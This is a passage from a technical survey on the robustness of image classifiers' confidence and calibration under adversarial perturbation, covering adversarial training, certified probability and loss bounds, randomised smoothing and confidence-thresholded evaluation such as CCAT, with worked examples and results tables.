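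Their theory covers two classes. Let $z$ be the true probability of the first class, and suppose the attacker can always lower the probability of the recorded class by $\beta$. The robust cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives the first class

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

on the unperturbed image. If $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this is 0.74. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident, which leaves an attacker further to go to make it overconfident. As for the other direction, a two-class network is most uncertain at the decision boundary, so training that keeps images from reaching the boundary also keeps them from becoming maximally uncertain.

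Both steps have gaps. The formula takes $\beta$ as given, but training can reduce it. As with the blurred photograph earlier, an unrestricted classifier does best by giving the true probability at every point the attacker can reach, which makes $\beta$ zero and removes the underconfidence. The result therefore applies to networks that can't do this, which presumably includes real ones. In the second step, an attacker who can't cross the boundary may still be able to lower the confidence to 0.51, which is almost as uncertain as 0.50. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues say that the theory is limited to two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

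They tested 23 networks from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, at the leaderboard's usual budgets. For each of 8,000 images per data set, they searched for the highest and lowest entropy the attacker could cause. Entropy is a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and with ten classes it is at most 2.30. The attack that raised it was free to change the label. They also computed a signed version of ECE, reported here as accuracy minus confidence, so that positive values mean underconfidence. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show how much the results varied:

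| Network | Robust accuracy | Mean entropy range | Signed error, clean | After lowering confidence | After raising confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| A WideResNet-28-10 | 63.89% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.48% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.25% | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 |

The ResNet-18 has a narrower range than the most robust network in the test, although its robust accuracy is almost 19 points lower. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues describe range and robust accuracy as slightly correlated. The ResNet-18 also has the largest calibration error of all 15 networks before any attack. A classifier that gave the same probabilities for every image would have a range of zero, so a narrow range isn't good in itself.

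For 14 of the 15 networks, the attack that raised confidence brought the signed error closer to zero. These networks start out so underconfident that raising their confidence mostly corrects them on average.

Obadinma and colleagues also tested defences, using their maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
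| The same design, adversarially trained | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| The same design, trained on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 with compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three networks from RobustBench | 62.2–69.0% | 0.137–0.190 | 0.209–0.248 |

The three leaderboard networks lost little calibration under attack, which supports Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, but they were poorly calibrated to begin with. Training on calibration attacks helped less than ordinary adversarial training. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues proposed, moves low confidences into a narrow high range. This improves ECE because the network is usually right. However, it appears to keep predictions in the same order of confidence. If so, a wrong answer that the attack has made more confident than a right one remains more confident after scaling.

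Other results count against the idea that robust accuracy brings robust confidence:

- Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training meant to improve ordinary recognition, and concluded that it gave no significant protection. That is a little harsh. At a budget of 0.0005, its mean selective risk was 14.5%, half the ordinary network's 29.2%. At 0.005, though, it reached 57.0%, close to the worst its accuracy allowed.
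- *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on entropy exposed weak calibration in an adversarially trained model that was nominally robust to standard attacks.
- Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many adversarial training methods under identical conditions. Several raised robust accuracy while making uncertainty a worse guide to which predictions were wrong. They used AutoAttack, which tries to change labels, so this isn't direct evidence about attacks that preserve them.

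Adversarial training seems to narrow the range over which an attacker can move confidence, at least for attack budgets like those used in training. Often this is because the trained model has low confidence to begin with, and the training doesn't reliably keep confidence higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Someone who needs robust confidence therefore has to measure it or prove it. For example, *CalCErt* (2026) derives upper bounds on miscalibration under attack.

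### What a strictly convex loss measures here

Average cross-entropy on the ten images rises from 0.180 to 0.535 when the attacker lowers confidence on the nine right answers, and to 0.536 when the attacker raises confidence on the wrong one. The average alone doesn't show which attack occurred, although the first stops the system from accepting anything and the second makes it accept an error. Averaging separately over right and wrong predictions would distinguish them. The first attack raises the mean loss on the right answers from 0.083 to 0.478, and the second raises the loss on the wrong answer from 1.05 to 4.61.

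With three or more classes, an attack can increase confidence in a wrong label without changing the cross-entropy. Suppose the first class is true and an attack moves the output from (0.30, 0.36, 0.34) to (0.30, 0.69, 0.01). Confidence in the wrong label nearly doubles, but the cross-entropy stays at 1.204 because the true class still has probability 0.30. The Brier score rises from 0.735 to 0.966.

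The loss can also fall under an attack. If a two-class system has confidence 0.60 on nine right answers and one wrong one, its average cross-entropy is 0.551. An attacker who raises all ten confidences to 0.90 reduces it to 0.325, because the total loss on the nine right answers falls by more than the loss on the wrong one rises. All ten answers, including the wrong one, now pass a confidence threshold of 0.8. Robust loss doesn't have this problem, because it is the maximum over perturbations that keep the label as well as those that change it. The true robust cross-entropy is therefore at least as high as the cross-entropy under any such attack.

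Even so, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better ranking. At the largest budget, the AdvProp network had a lower cross-entropy than the ordinary one, 2.537 against 2.837, but a slightly higher mean selective risk, mostly because it was less accurate. A clearer case is the ResNet-50 that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked through substitute networks. When they raised the budget from 0.005 to 0.05, its cross-entropy fell from 2.615 to 2.494 while its mean selective risk rose from 43.7% to 45.7%. This can happen because the loss depends on the confidence values, while selective prediction depends only on their order. Rabanser (2025) similarly argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone can't repair a bad ranking.

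## Certificates for labels, confidence and loss

An attack that finds no harmful perturbation doesn't prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten 8 that a small network still labelled correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation budget found a version that the network labelled 2. A certificate rules out such misses, but most guarantee only the label.

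### Four guarantees

A certificate for a single input can guarantee any of three things about every perturbation within the budget:

- The predicted label doesn't change.
- The true class's probability stays above a floor.
- The loss stays below a ceiling.

For a whole data set, a certificate can also limit how far average confidence may drift from accuracy.

Guaranteeing that the correct class has probability at least $p$ is equivalent to guaranteeing that the cross-entropy loss is at most $-\log p$. It also guarantees that the Brier score is at most $2(1-p)^2$, because the score is highest when a single wrong class has all the remaining probability.

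A floor above 1/2 on the correct class's probability certifies the label. A lower floor also suffices if it exceeds the highest probability any other class can reach. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses both tests. With ten classes, a certified label alone guarantees only that the correct class's probability is at least 0.10 and the cross-entropy is at most 2.303, the loss of a uniform guess.

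A calibration bound guarantees nothing about any single input. The earlier classifier that gave "horse" 0.70 on every image was perfectly calibrated but got every deer wrong. But high probability floors guarantee good calibration. If every input has a floor of 0.80, every label is right and every confidence is between 0.80 and 1, so the calibration error is at most 0.20. Correct labels alone don't guarantee good calibration, because the confidence could be anywhere from $1/K$ to 1.

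### From logit bounds to a loss ceiling

Interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues studied, tracks a range for every pixel and unit in the network. Each pixel starts with the range from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes twice one pixel minus another, the pixels are 0.5 and 0.3, and the budget $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The unit's value is 0.7 at the centre and can move by at most $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so its range is 0.4 to 1.0. If the activation function never decreases, applying it to both ends of this range gives the range of its output. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for each logit and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

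Let $l_y$ be the lower bound on the true class's logit and $u_j$ the upper bound on rival $j$'s. The label is safe if $l_y$ is greater than every $u_j$. As the earlier formula for cross-entropy in terms of logits shows, the true class's probability falls whenever a rival's logit rises or its own logit drops. It is therefore lowest when every logit is at its worst bound, which gives

$$p_y \ge \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{u_j - l_y}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log p_y \le \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{u_j - l_y}\Big)$$

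Here are three cases with three classes and a lower bound of 2 on the true class's logit:

| Upper bounds on the rivals | Label certified | Probability floor | Cross-entropy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | yes | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| 1.9 and 1.9 | yes | 0.356 | 1.033 |
| 2.1 and −3 | no | 0.474 | 0.748 |

The bounds in the second row certify the label but guarantee it a probability barely above that of a uniform guess. The bounds in the third row guarantee a higher probability because the second rival is so weak, even though they don't certify the label.

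If the bounds certify the label, the same worst logits also give the highest Brier score, which is 0.180 in the first row and 0.622 in the second. Without a certified label, other logits within the bounds can give a higher score, because raising the logit of an unlikely wrong class may spread probability more evenly among the wrong classes and lower the score.

These guarantees hold even if the worst-case logits can't all occur together, but they may then be weaker than necessary. Suppose the true class's logit is $a + 2$ and a rival's is $a + 1$, where the attacker can move $a$ between −1 and 1. Separate bounds allow a true-class logit of 1 and a rival logit of 2, so the label test fails and the lower bound on the true class's probability is 0.269. But the true class always leads by exactly 1, so its probability is always 0.731. Gowal and colleagues reduce this gap by bounding the difference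 between two logits directly in the network's last layer.

They also train on these bounds, with a loss that ends up giving equal weight to ordinary cross-entropy and cross-entropy at the worst logits. Training thus computes a certified upper bound on the loss for every image, but they report verified error, the share of test images whose label they couldn't prove safe. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they lowered it from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%. Newer methods mix the verifier's upper bound on the loss with the lower bound from an attack, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes.

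### Certified losses for an ensemble

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported certified losses in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. They noted that most earlier verification had covered only the logits. Their method bounds softmax above and below with curves that a convex solver can handle. Maximising the Brier score is hard because it is convex, so they replace each square in it with a straight line joining its values at the two ends of the probability's range. The line lies above the curve, so the result is still a valid upper bound.

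They applied this to ensembles of five networks, using the first 100 test images of each data set. These are the lowest average ceilings they obtained, with max-norm budgets:

| | No attack | 2/256 | 3/256 | 4/256 | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.251 | 0.420 | 0.690 | 2.303 |
| MNIST, Brier score | 0.048 | 0.131 | 0.234 | 0.403 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 1.538 | 2.014 | 2.433 | 2.940 | 2.303 |
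| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.690 | 0.917 | 1.114 | 1.324 | 0.900 |

By the bounds given earlier, the Brier ceiling of 0.131 on MNIST means that an attacker can force errors on at most 26% of the images. The cross-entropy ceiling of 0.251 gives a weaker limit of 36%. At 4/256, the Brier ceiling still guarantees that 19% of the labels are safe, while the cross-entropy ceiling guarantees almost none.

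On CIFAR-10 the ensemble was weak even without an attack, and at perturbations of 3/256 and above both upper bounds are worse than a uniform guess would score. The bounds may be loose, so an attacker may not be able to do that much damage. The calculation took about 90 seconds per image with a general-purpose solver.

### Randomised smoothing

Interval methods become loose or expensive on large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019, and it works like this:

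1. Make many copies of the image, often 100,000, and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each.
2. Let the network label every copy, and return the label with the most votes.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit $p$ on the winner's true share of the votes, with a small chance of error such as 0.1%.
4. If $p$ is above 1/2, certify the label within a Euclidean radius of

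$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With a separate upper limit $p_2$ on the runner-up's share, the radius takes the more general form $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$.

The guarantee holds because moving the image moves its cloud of noisy copies with it, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. In the worst case, the copies that vote for the winning label all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the image straight towards the other side. After a move of length $R$, the winning label's share of the votes is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma)$. Setting this share to 1/2 and solving for $R$ gives the certified radius.

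The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier, which returns the majority label, and not to the network that casts the votes. It also ignores how sure the network was of each vote. Suppose two networks each give the same label to 95% of the noisy copies, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and two classes:

| Network | Winner's probability where it gets the vote | Winner's probability elsewhere | Average | Certified radius |
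|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.509 | 0.41 |
| Confident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.941 | 0.41 |

When randomized smoothing certifies a label by counting votes, a vote cast with 51% confidence counts as much as one cast with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* and found that, with $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius had very little correlation with the network's confidence. Many ImageNet images had a large radius and low confidence, and some CIFAR-10 images had a small radius and high confidence.

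With three or more classes, the label with the most votes can differ from the label with the highest average probability. If 51% of the copies give (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and the rest give (0, 1, 0), the first class wins the vote, but the average is about (0.17, 0.66, 0.17).

### A floor under the average score

Kumar and colleagues average the network's probabilities over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. The smoothed classifier then outputs a probability for each class. If $e$ is a lower limit on a class's average, then anywhere within a distance $R$ the average is at least

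$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(e) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the worst-case vote share again, with the average in place of the share. For $e = 0.90$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and assuming that the class is the true one, it gives:

| Euclidean radius | Probability floor | Cross-entropy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | 0.783 | 0.245 |
| 0.50 | 0.611 | 0.493 |
| 0.64 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

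One calculation gives a minimum probability for the predicted class at every perturbation size. It guarantees the label up to a size of 0.64, but guarantees a probability of at least 0.75 only up to about 0.30. If the classifier's prediction is wrong, the minimum for the predicted class is not useful for bounding the loss, but the evaluator can apply the same formula to the true class.

The simple formula assumes the worst network with the given average, one that outputs 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other. Kumar and colleagues point out that the network's outputs on the noisy copies contain much more information than their average. If the network outputs 0.55 on every copy, the average can't fall below 0.55 however far the image moves, yet the simple formula allows it to drop below 1/2 after a move of $0.13\sigma$.

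Their tighter bound uses several probability levels, $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_n$. For each level, the share of copies that reach it, $p_{s_j}$, behaves like a vote share, so the vote formula limits how far it can fall. Adding up the levels, with $s_0 = 0$, gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{s_j}) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose the classifier gives the class a confidence of 0.80 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.60 on the other 40%, for an average of 0.72, and the attacker moves the image by $\sigma/2$. The simple lower bound on the average confidence after the attack is 0.533. The tighter bound uses the fact that confidence is at least 0.60 on every copy, so the attack can reduce only the additional 0.20. This gives a lower bound of $0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.403 \approx 0.681$.

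Those figures assume that the shares are known exactly. With 100,000 copies and an error chance of 0.1%, each share is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points. This uncertainty shrinks the radius in the 0.55 example from unlimited to about $1.17\sigma$, where the radius is the distance at which the floor reaches 1/2. The simple bound reaches 1/2 at $0.11\sigma$, so the extra information still extends the radius about tenfold.

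In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the tighter bound certified noticeably more images at a given confidence threshold, for example at a radius of 0.25. Kumar and colleagues also certified the average margin between the top class and its strongest rival. This certificate did slightly better when only the label mattered. They stress that these certificates don't make the probabilities accurate. A classifier can be certified to stay above 0.90 confidence on an image it gets wrong.

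### Training smoothed classifiers with confidence in mind

Papers on smoothing often use "confidence" to mean the vote share, which is a different quantity from the network's average probability. The vote share determines the certified radius, so training that raises it for correct labels also enlarges the radius.

In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) investigated what keeps the certified radius small. On clean CIFAR-10 images, their smoothed network gave the true class 66.4% of the votes on average. After attacks with a Euclidean budget of 3, the strongest wrong class had 71.8%, and with a budget of 5 it had 82.0%. The network was therefore more confident in wrong labels on attacked images than in right labels on clean ones. A point with a large vote share has a large certified radius, so a confidently mislabelled point near the original image limits the original's certified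 radius.

Their remedy starts with a gradient attack with no fixed budget. The trainer blends the original image with the attacked one, going at most halfway, and moves the target probabilities towards uniform in the same proportion. This trains the network to be less confident as an image moves away from the original. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.737, slightly above the previous best of 0.720.

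Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, treat easy and hard images differently during training. They make a few noisy copies of each image and count how many the network labels correctly. If it gets some wrong, they train mainly on the copies with the lowest loss, so that the network doesn't have to memorise noise that hides the object. If it gets them all right, they also search near those copies for the most damaging noise and train on that. The method improved certified radii across several data sets. Both papers use confidence to make labels more robust, and neither certifies the probabilities for their own sake.

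### Certified calibration

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, combined the confidence intervals for individual inputs into a guarantee of how reliable the confidences are across the whole data set, which the separate intervals don't directly show. Their method needs two certificates for each input $n$. One guarantees that the predicted label can't change, and the other guarantees that its confidence stays between $l_n$ and $u_n$.

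They use the top-label Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness $c_n$ is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Since the attacker can't change the labels, the worst case is easy to find. The attacker lowers confidence as far as possible on right answers and raises it as far as possible on wrong ones:

$$\text{certified Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[c_n(1-l_n)^2 + (1-c_n)\,u_n^2\Big]$$

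Calibration error is harder, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when two predictions fall in the same bin. Take one right prediction whose confidence can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80 and one wrong prediction whose confidence can be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.65, with bins that are 0.10 wide:

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction | Top-label Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
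| No attack | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.199 | 0.415 |
| Worst for the Brier score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.291 | 0.125 |
| Worst for calibration error | 0.60 | just under 0.60 | 0.260 | just under 0.500 |

The attack that maximises the Brier score puts both predictions in the same bin, where most of the calibration error cancels. To maximise calibration error, the attacker instead keeps the wrong prediction's confidence just below that bin.

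Finding the worst-case calibration error over thousands of inputs means choosing a bin and a confidence for every prediction at the same time. Emde and colleagues wrote this as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables for the bins, and solved it approximately with a numerical method that takes under two minutes for 7,000 inputs and 15 bins. This method found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than a gradient search did.

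They call the result an approximate certificate. The solver finds confidences that produce a large error, but others may produce a larger one, so its answer isn't a proven upper bound. A cruder bound is easy to prove. Cancellation can only reduce the calibration error, so the error never exceeds the average of the worst individual gaps. In the example, that average is $(0.40 + 0.65)/2 = 0.525$, not far above the true worst case. The square root of the certified Brier score, 0.54 here, is also an upper bound.

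The experiments used smoothed networks. Between radius zero and radius 0.25, the certified Brier score roughly doubled for networks with little smoothing noise, but rose by less than 50% for those with more. However, more noise made the score worse at small radii.

Emde and colleagues also fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on attacks that maximise the Brier score or the calibration error. These are the best results among networks within three percentage points of the highest certified accuracy:

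| Euclidean radius | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
| Certified Brier score, ordinary adversarial training | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.289 | 0.363 |
| The same, trained on Brier attacks | 0.081 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.325 |
| The same, trained on calibration attacks | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.209 | 0.249 |
| Approximate calibration error, ordinary adversarial training | 0.109 | 0.278 | 0.493 | 0.564 |
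| The same, trained on Brier attacks | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.413 | 0.521 |
| The same, trained on calibration attacks | 0.101 | 0.272 | 0.422 | 0.471 |

The new training helps most at large radii, where the guarantees are weakest. At a radius of 1.00, the best network scores only slightly better than 0.25, the top-label Brier score of a classifier that always reports a confidence of 0.50. The gains on ImageNet were marginal.

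These scores cover only inputs whose labels are certified at the given radius. As the radius grows, more inputs drop out, and a network could score better because it fails to certify difficult ones. An evaluator could prevent this by giving every uncertified input the maximum score of 1. In these experiments, the labels come from votes and the confidences from average probabilities, which can in principle favour different classes.

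The top-label score also differs from a loss on the true label. If the first class is true, outputs of (0.40, 0.60, 0) and (0, 0.60, 0.40) both have a top-label score of 0.36, but their cross-entropies are 0.916 and infinity. With three or more classes, a certified top-label score therefore does not bound cross-entropy when some predicted labels are wrong. To bound it, an evaluator must certify the true class's probability on every input.

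*CalCErt* presents a method for medical images that takes less computation because it needs neither smoothing nor retraining. Its bound for each confidence bin is the sum of three terms: the calibration error on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and the perturbation radius multiplied by the steepest slope of the confidence at any clean image in the bin. The slope at the original image doesn't limit the slope elsewhere within the radius, so the bound isn't strictly proven. The sampling allowance also doesn't cover labels that the attacker flips. In tests with a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the bound held for 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled those used for calibration, and for far fewer when they didn't.

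### What a certified accuracy promises

Suppose a paper reports that a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier has a certified accuracy of 60% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. This means that on 60% of the test images, the classifier gives the right label and keeps it under every perturbation of length 0.5 or less. No attack within that limit can bring its accuracy on the test images below 60%, except for the small chance that random sampling error made the certified figure too high.

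The figure gives no useful guarantee about probabilities. At the edge of the radius, the winning label's vote share may be barely above one half, and its average probability may be lower still. The figure also doesn't cover the usual max-norm budget of 8/255, because a Euclidean radius of 0.5 includes every max-norm perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image only up to about 2.3/255. As Tramèr and colleagues showed with altered digits, a label can also be provably stable even after the image has changed enough to make that label wrong.

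*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, distinguishes exact methods such as interval propagation from high-probability methods such as smoothing. Even the exact methods assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. When they measured perturbations with ordinary computer arithmetic, they succeeded on up to 15% of inputs for an MNIST neural network and on more than half for random linear classifiers. They still found some examples with a stricter measurement, but fewer. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't a reliable fix, because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. They propose rounding every step of the calculation in the safe direction instead.

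### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work makes certificates cheaper or tighter:

- Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the noisy sampling with a direct calculation on probabilities. This cuts the cost per image nearly tenfold on standard benchmarks, and by up to 494 times on small devices.
- *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new certified radius from how quickly the classifier's output can change, and narrows the statistical uncertainty in the vote shares.
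- Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the tightest possible bound on a weighted sum of softmax outputs when only a range for each input score is known. They use it inside the attention layers of transformers, to certify more labels. Any further improvement needs information about how the scores move together, as in the example where two logits shared the term $a$.

Probability bounds are also used in conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. An attacker can break this guarantee by lowering the true class's score until it drops out of the set. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains how to use smoothing to bound this drop and work out how much larger the set must be. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces this increase in set size by replacing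 the proof for each input with a guarantee that holds on average over inputs. An average guarantee may be enough for a system judged on its overall error rate, but it doesn't ensure that any particular patient's or borrower's prediction is safe.

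## Measures that combine correctness and confidence

A classifier that is unsure can return several labels, as in conformal prediction, or reject the input. If it can reject inputs, an evaluator can count wrong labels only on the inputs the classifier accepts. Confidence then affects the score only by determining which inputs are accepted.

### Wrong only with low confidence

Wu and colleagues proposed that a robust classifier may mislabel points near a natural image, but not with high confidence. Their separation property limits the share $q$ of inputs on which an attacker can make the classifier assign a probability of at least $p$ to a wrong class. With $p = 0.9$, a wrong label at 55% confidence is acceptable because the system can reject it. They also tried searching near a low-confidence input for a point that the classifier labels more confidently, and returning that point's label.

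A low robust cross-entropy guarantees this property. For a robust cross-entropy of 0.2, the earlier bound limits $q$ to about 9% at $p = 0.9$ and to 2.9% at $p = 0.999$. If $R$ is instead the robust value of the squared loss $(1-p_y)^2$, the bound is $R/p^2$, which never drops below $R$, even as $p$ approaches 1.

The converse is false, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability on all attacked images is never confidently wrong, yet its robust cross-entropy is $\log K$. A fixed threshold $p$ also makes the property easy to fake, since dividing all the logits by a large number pushes every probability towards $1/K$, and then no wrong class reaches 0.9. The threshold therefore has to depend on how confident the classifier is on ordinary images.

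### A threshold set on clean images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, set the threshold $\tau$ using only clean held-out images that the classifier labels correctly. They chose it so that at least 99% of those images have a confidence of $\tau$ or more. If $c$ is the confidence and $f$ the predicted label, the thresholded robust error is

$$\frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\; c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau} \mathbf{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n]}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}$$

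The numerator counts the images on which an attacker can force an accepted mistake. The denominator counts the images with at least one accepted version, either the original or a perturbed one within the budget. With $\tau = 0$, the formula gives ordinary robust error.

Suppose that out of 100 images, the attacker can force an accepted mistake on 30, and the classifier rejects every version of another 10. The score is 30/90, or 33%. The score stays the same whether or not the attacker can make the classifier reject correct answers on the remaining 60 images.

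The usual attack, which maximizes cross-entropy, is a poor test of a classifier that rejects inputs when its highest class probability is below $\tau$. Suppose the first of three classes is true and $\tau$ is 0.6. An attacker who minimizes the true class's probability, $p_y$, would choose an output of (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) over (0.25, 0.75, 0), but the classifier rejects the first and accepts the second. Stutz and colleagues therefore maximized the probability of the most likely wrong class.

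### Training for low confidence under attack

Their training method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the network to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original. ("Calibrated" here doesn't mean that confidence matches accuracy.) The trainer attacks half of each batch and replaces the one-hot target on those images with a blend of the one-hot and uniform targets:

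$$\lambda\,\text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\tfrac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)^{\rho}$$

With ten classes and their setting of $\rho = 10$, the target probability for the true class is 1 on the original image, 0.41 at a tenth of the perturbation budget and 0.10 from about half the budget onward. In an earlier version of the paper, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele also tried an exponential decay, which never quite reaches the uniform target.

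A strictly convex loss on the one-hot target rewards the opposite behaviour. Here are two possible outputs for an image at the edge of the budget:

| Output with ten classes | Cross-entropy, one-hot target | Cross-entropy, uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 for the true class, 0.01 for each other | 0.094 | 4.154 |
| 0.10 for every class | 2.303 | 2.303 |

A network that learned the CCAT targets perfectly would have a thresholded robust error of zero. Its robust cross-entropy would be 2.303, and its ordinary robust error would be 100%, because a tie counts as an error. How useful the network is depends on whether the system can still do its job while rejecting every tampered image.

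Stutz and colleagues argue that high confidence is hard to extend sensibly beyond the training budget, whereas a uniform output extends easily, so the network should also reject kinds of attack not used in training. They also give a two-point example in which ordinary adversarial training loses accuracy and CCAT does not. In terms of the earlier pictures, a horse has weight 0.7, a deer has weight 0.3, and the attacker can turn either into the other. Adversarial training gives "horse" 0.7 everywhere, so it mislabels the clean deer. CCAT gives "horse" 0.85 on the horse's picture and "deer" 0.65 on the deer's, so it labels both clean pictures correctly.

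They describe this as achieving both accuracy and robustness, but the result shows only clean accuracy. The attacker can still swap the two pictures, and any threshold that accepts the clean deer also accepts both mistakes. The thresholded robust error is then 100% for CCAT and 30% for adversarial training.

### What the experiments found

Stutz and colleagues trained small networks against max-norm attacks only, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other data sets. They then tested the networks with seven kinds of attack and kept the most confident mistake for each image. The last three columns give the thresholded robust error. The larger max-norm budget was 0.4 on MNIST and 0.06 on the other data sets, and the Euclidean budget was 3 on MNIST and 2 on the others.

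| Data set | Training | Clean error, no threshold | Training budget | Larger max norm | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.5% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 81.5% |
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.3% | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 3.4% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | CCAT | 2.9% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.6% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

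CCAT had lower clean error throughout and did far better against the Euclidean attacks. At the training budget it won only on SVHN.

The CCAT figures are also less reliable, because the method makes attacks harder to run. On SVHN, the best single attack on CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, while all attacks together produced 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, a single attack produced 52.1% and all attacks together 56.0%. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, later used stronger max-norm attacks on CCAT and counted rejected clean images as errors. At the perturbation budget used in training, CCAT's error on SVHN was 54.7%, compared with 53.9% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold. At larger budgets, CCAT kept its advantage only on MNIST.

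Without special training, a model's confidence is a poor way to detect attacks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared clean images with images attacked at 2/255. In a random pair, the attacked image had the lower confidence only about 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Checking whether the prediction survived mild changes such as blur or a small rotation identified the attacked image 83% of the time. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then succeeded much less often in changing the label.

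Attacks succeed even more often when the attacker knows the confidence threshold. In *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), attacks aimed at an ordinary classifier's threshold got past it more than 97% of the time on three data sets. A second network, which checked the classifier's answers and was trained on attacks against itself, caught 39% to 47% of max-norm attacks while rejecting about 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, about 95% of Euclidean attacks still got through.

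### When the attacker wants a rejection

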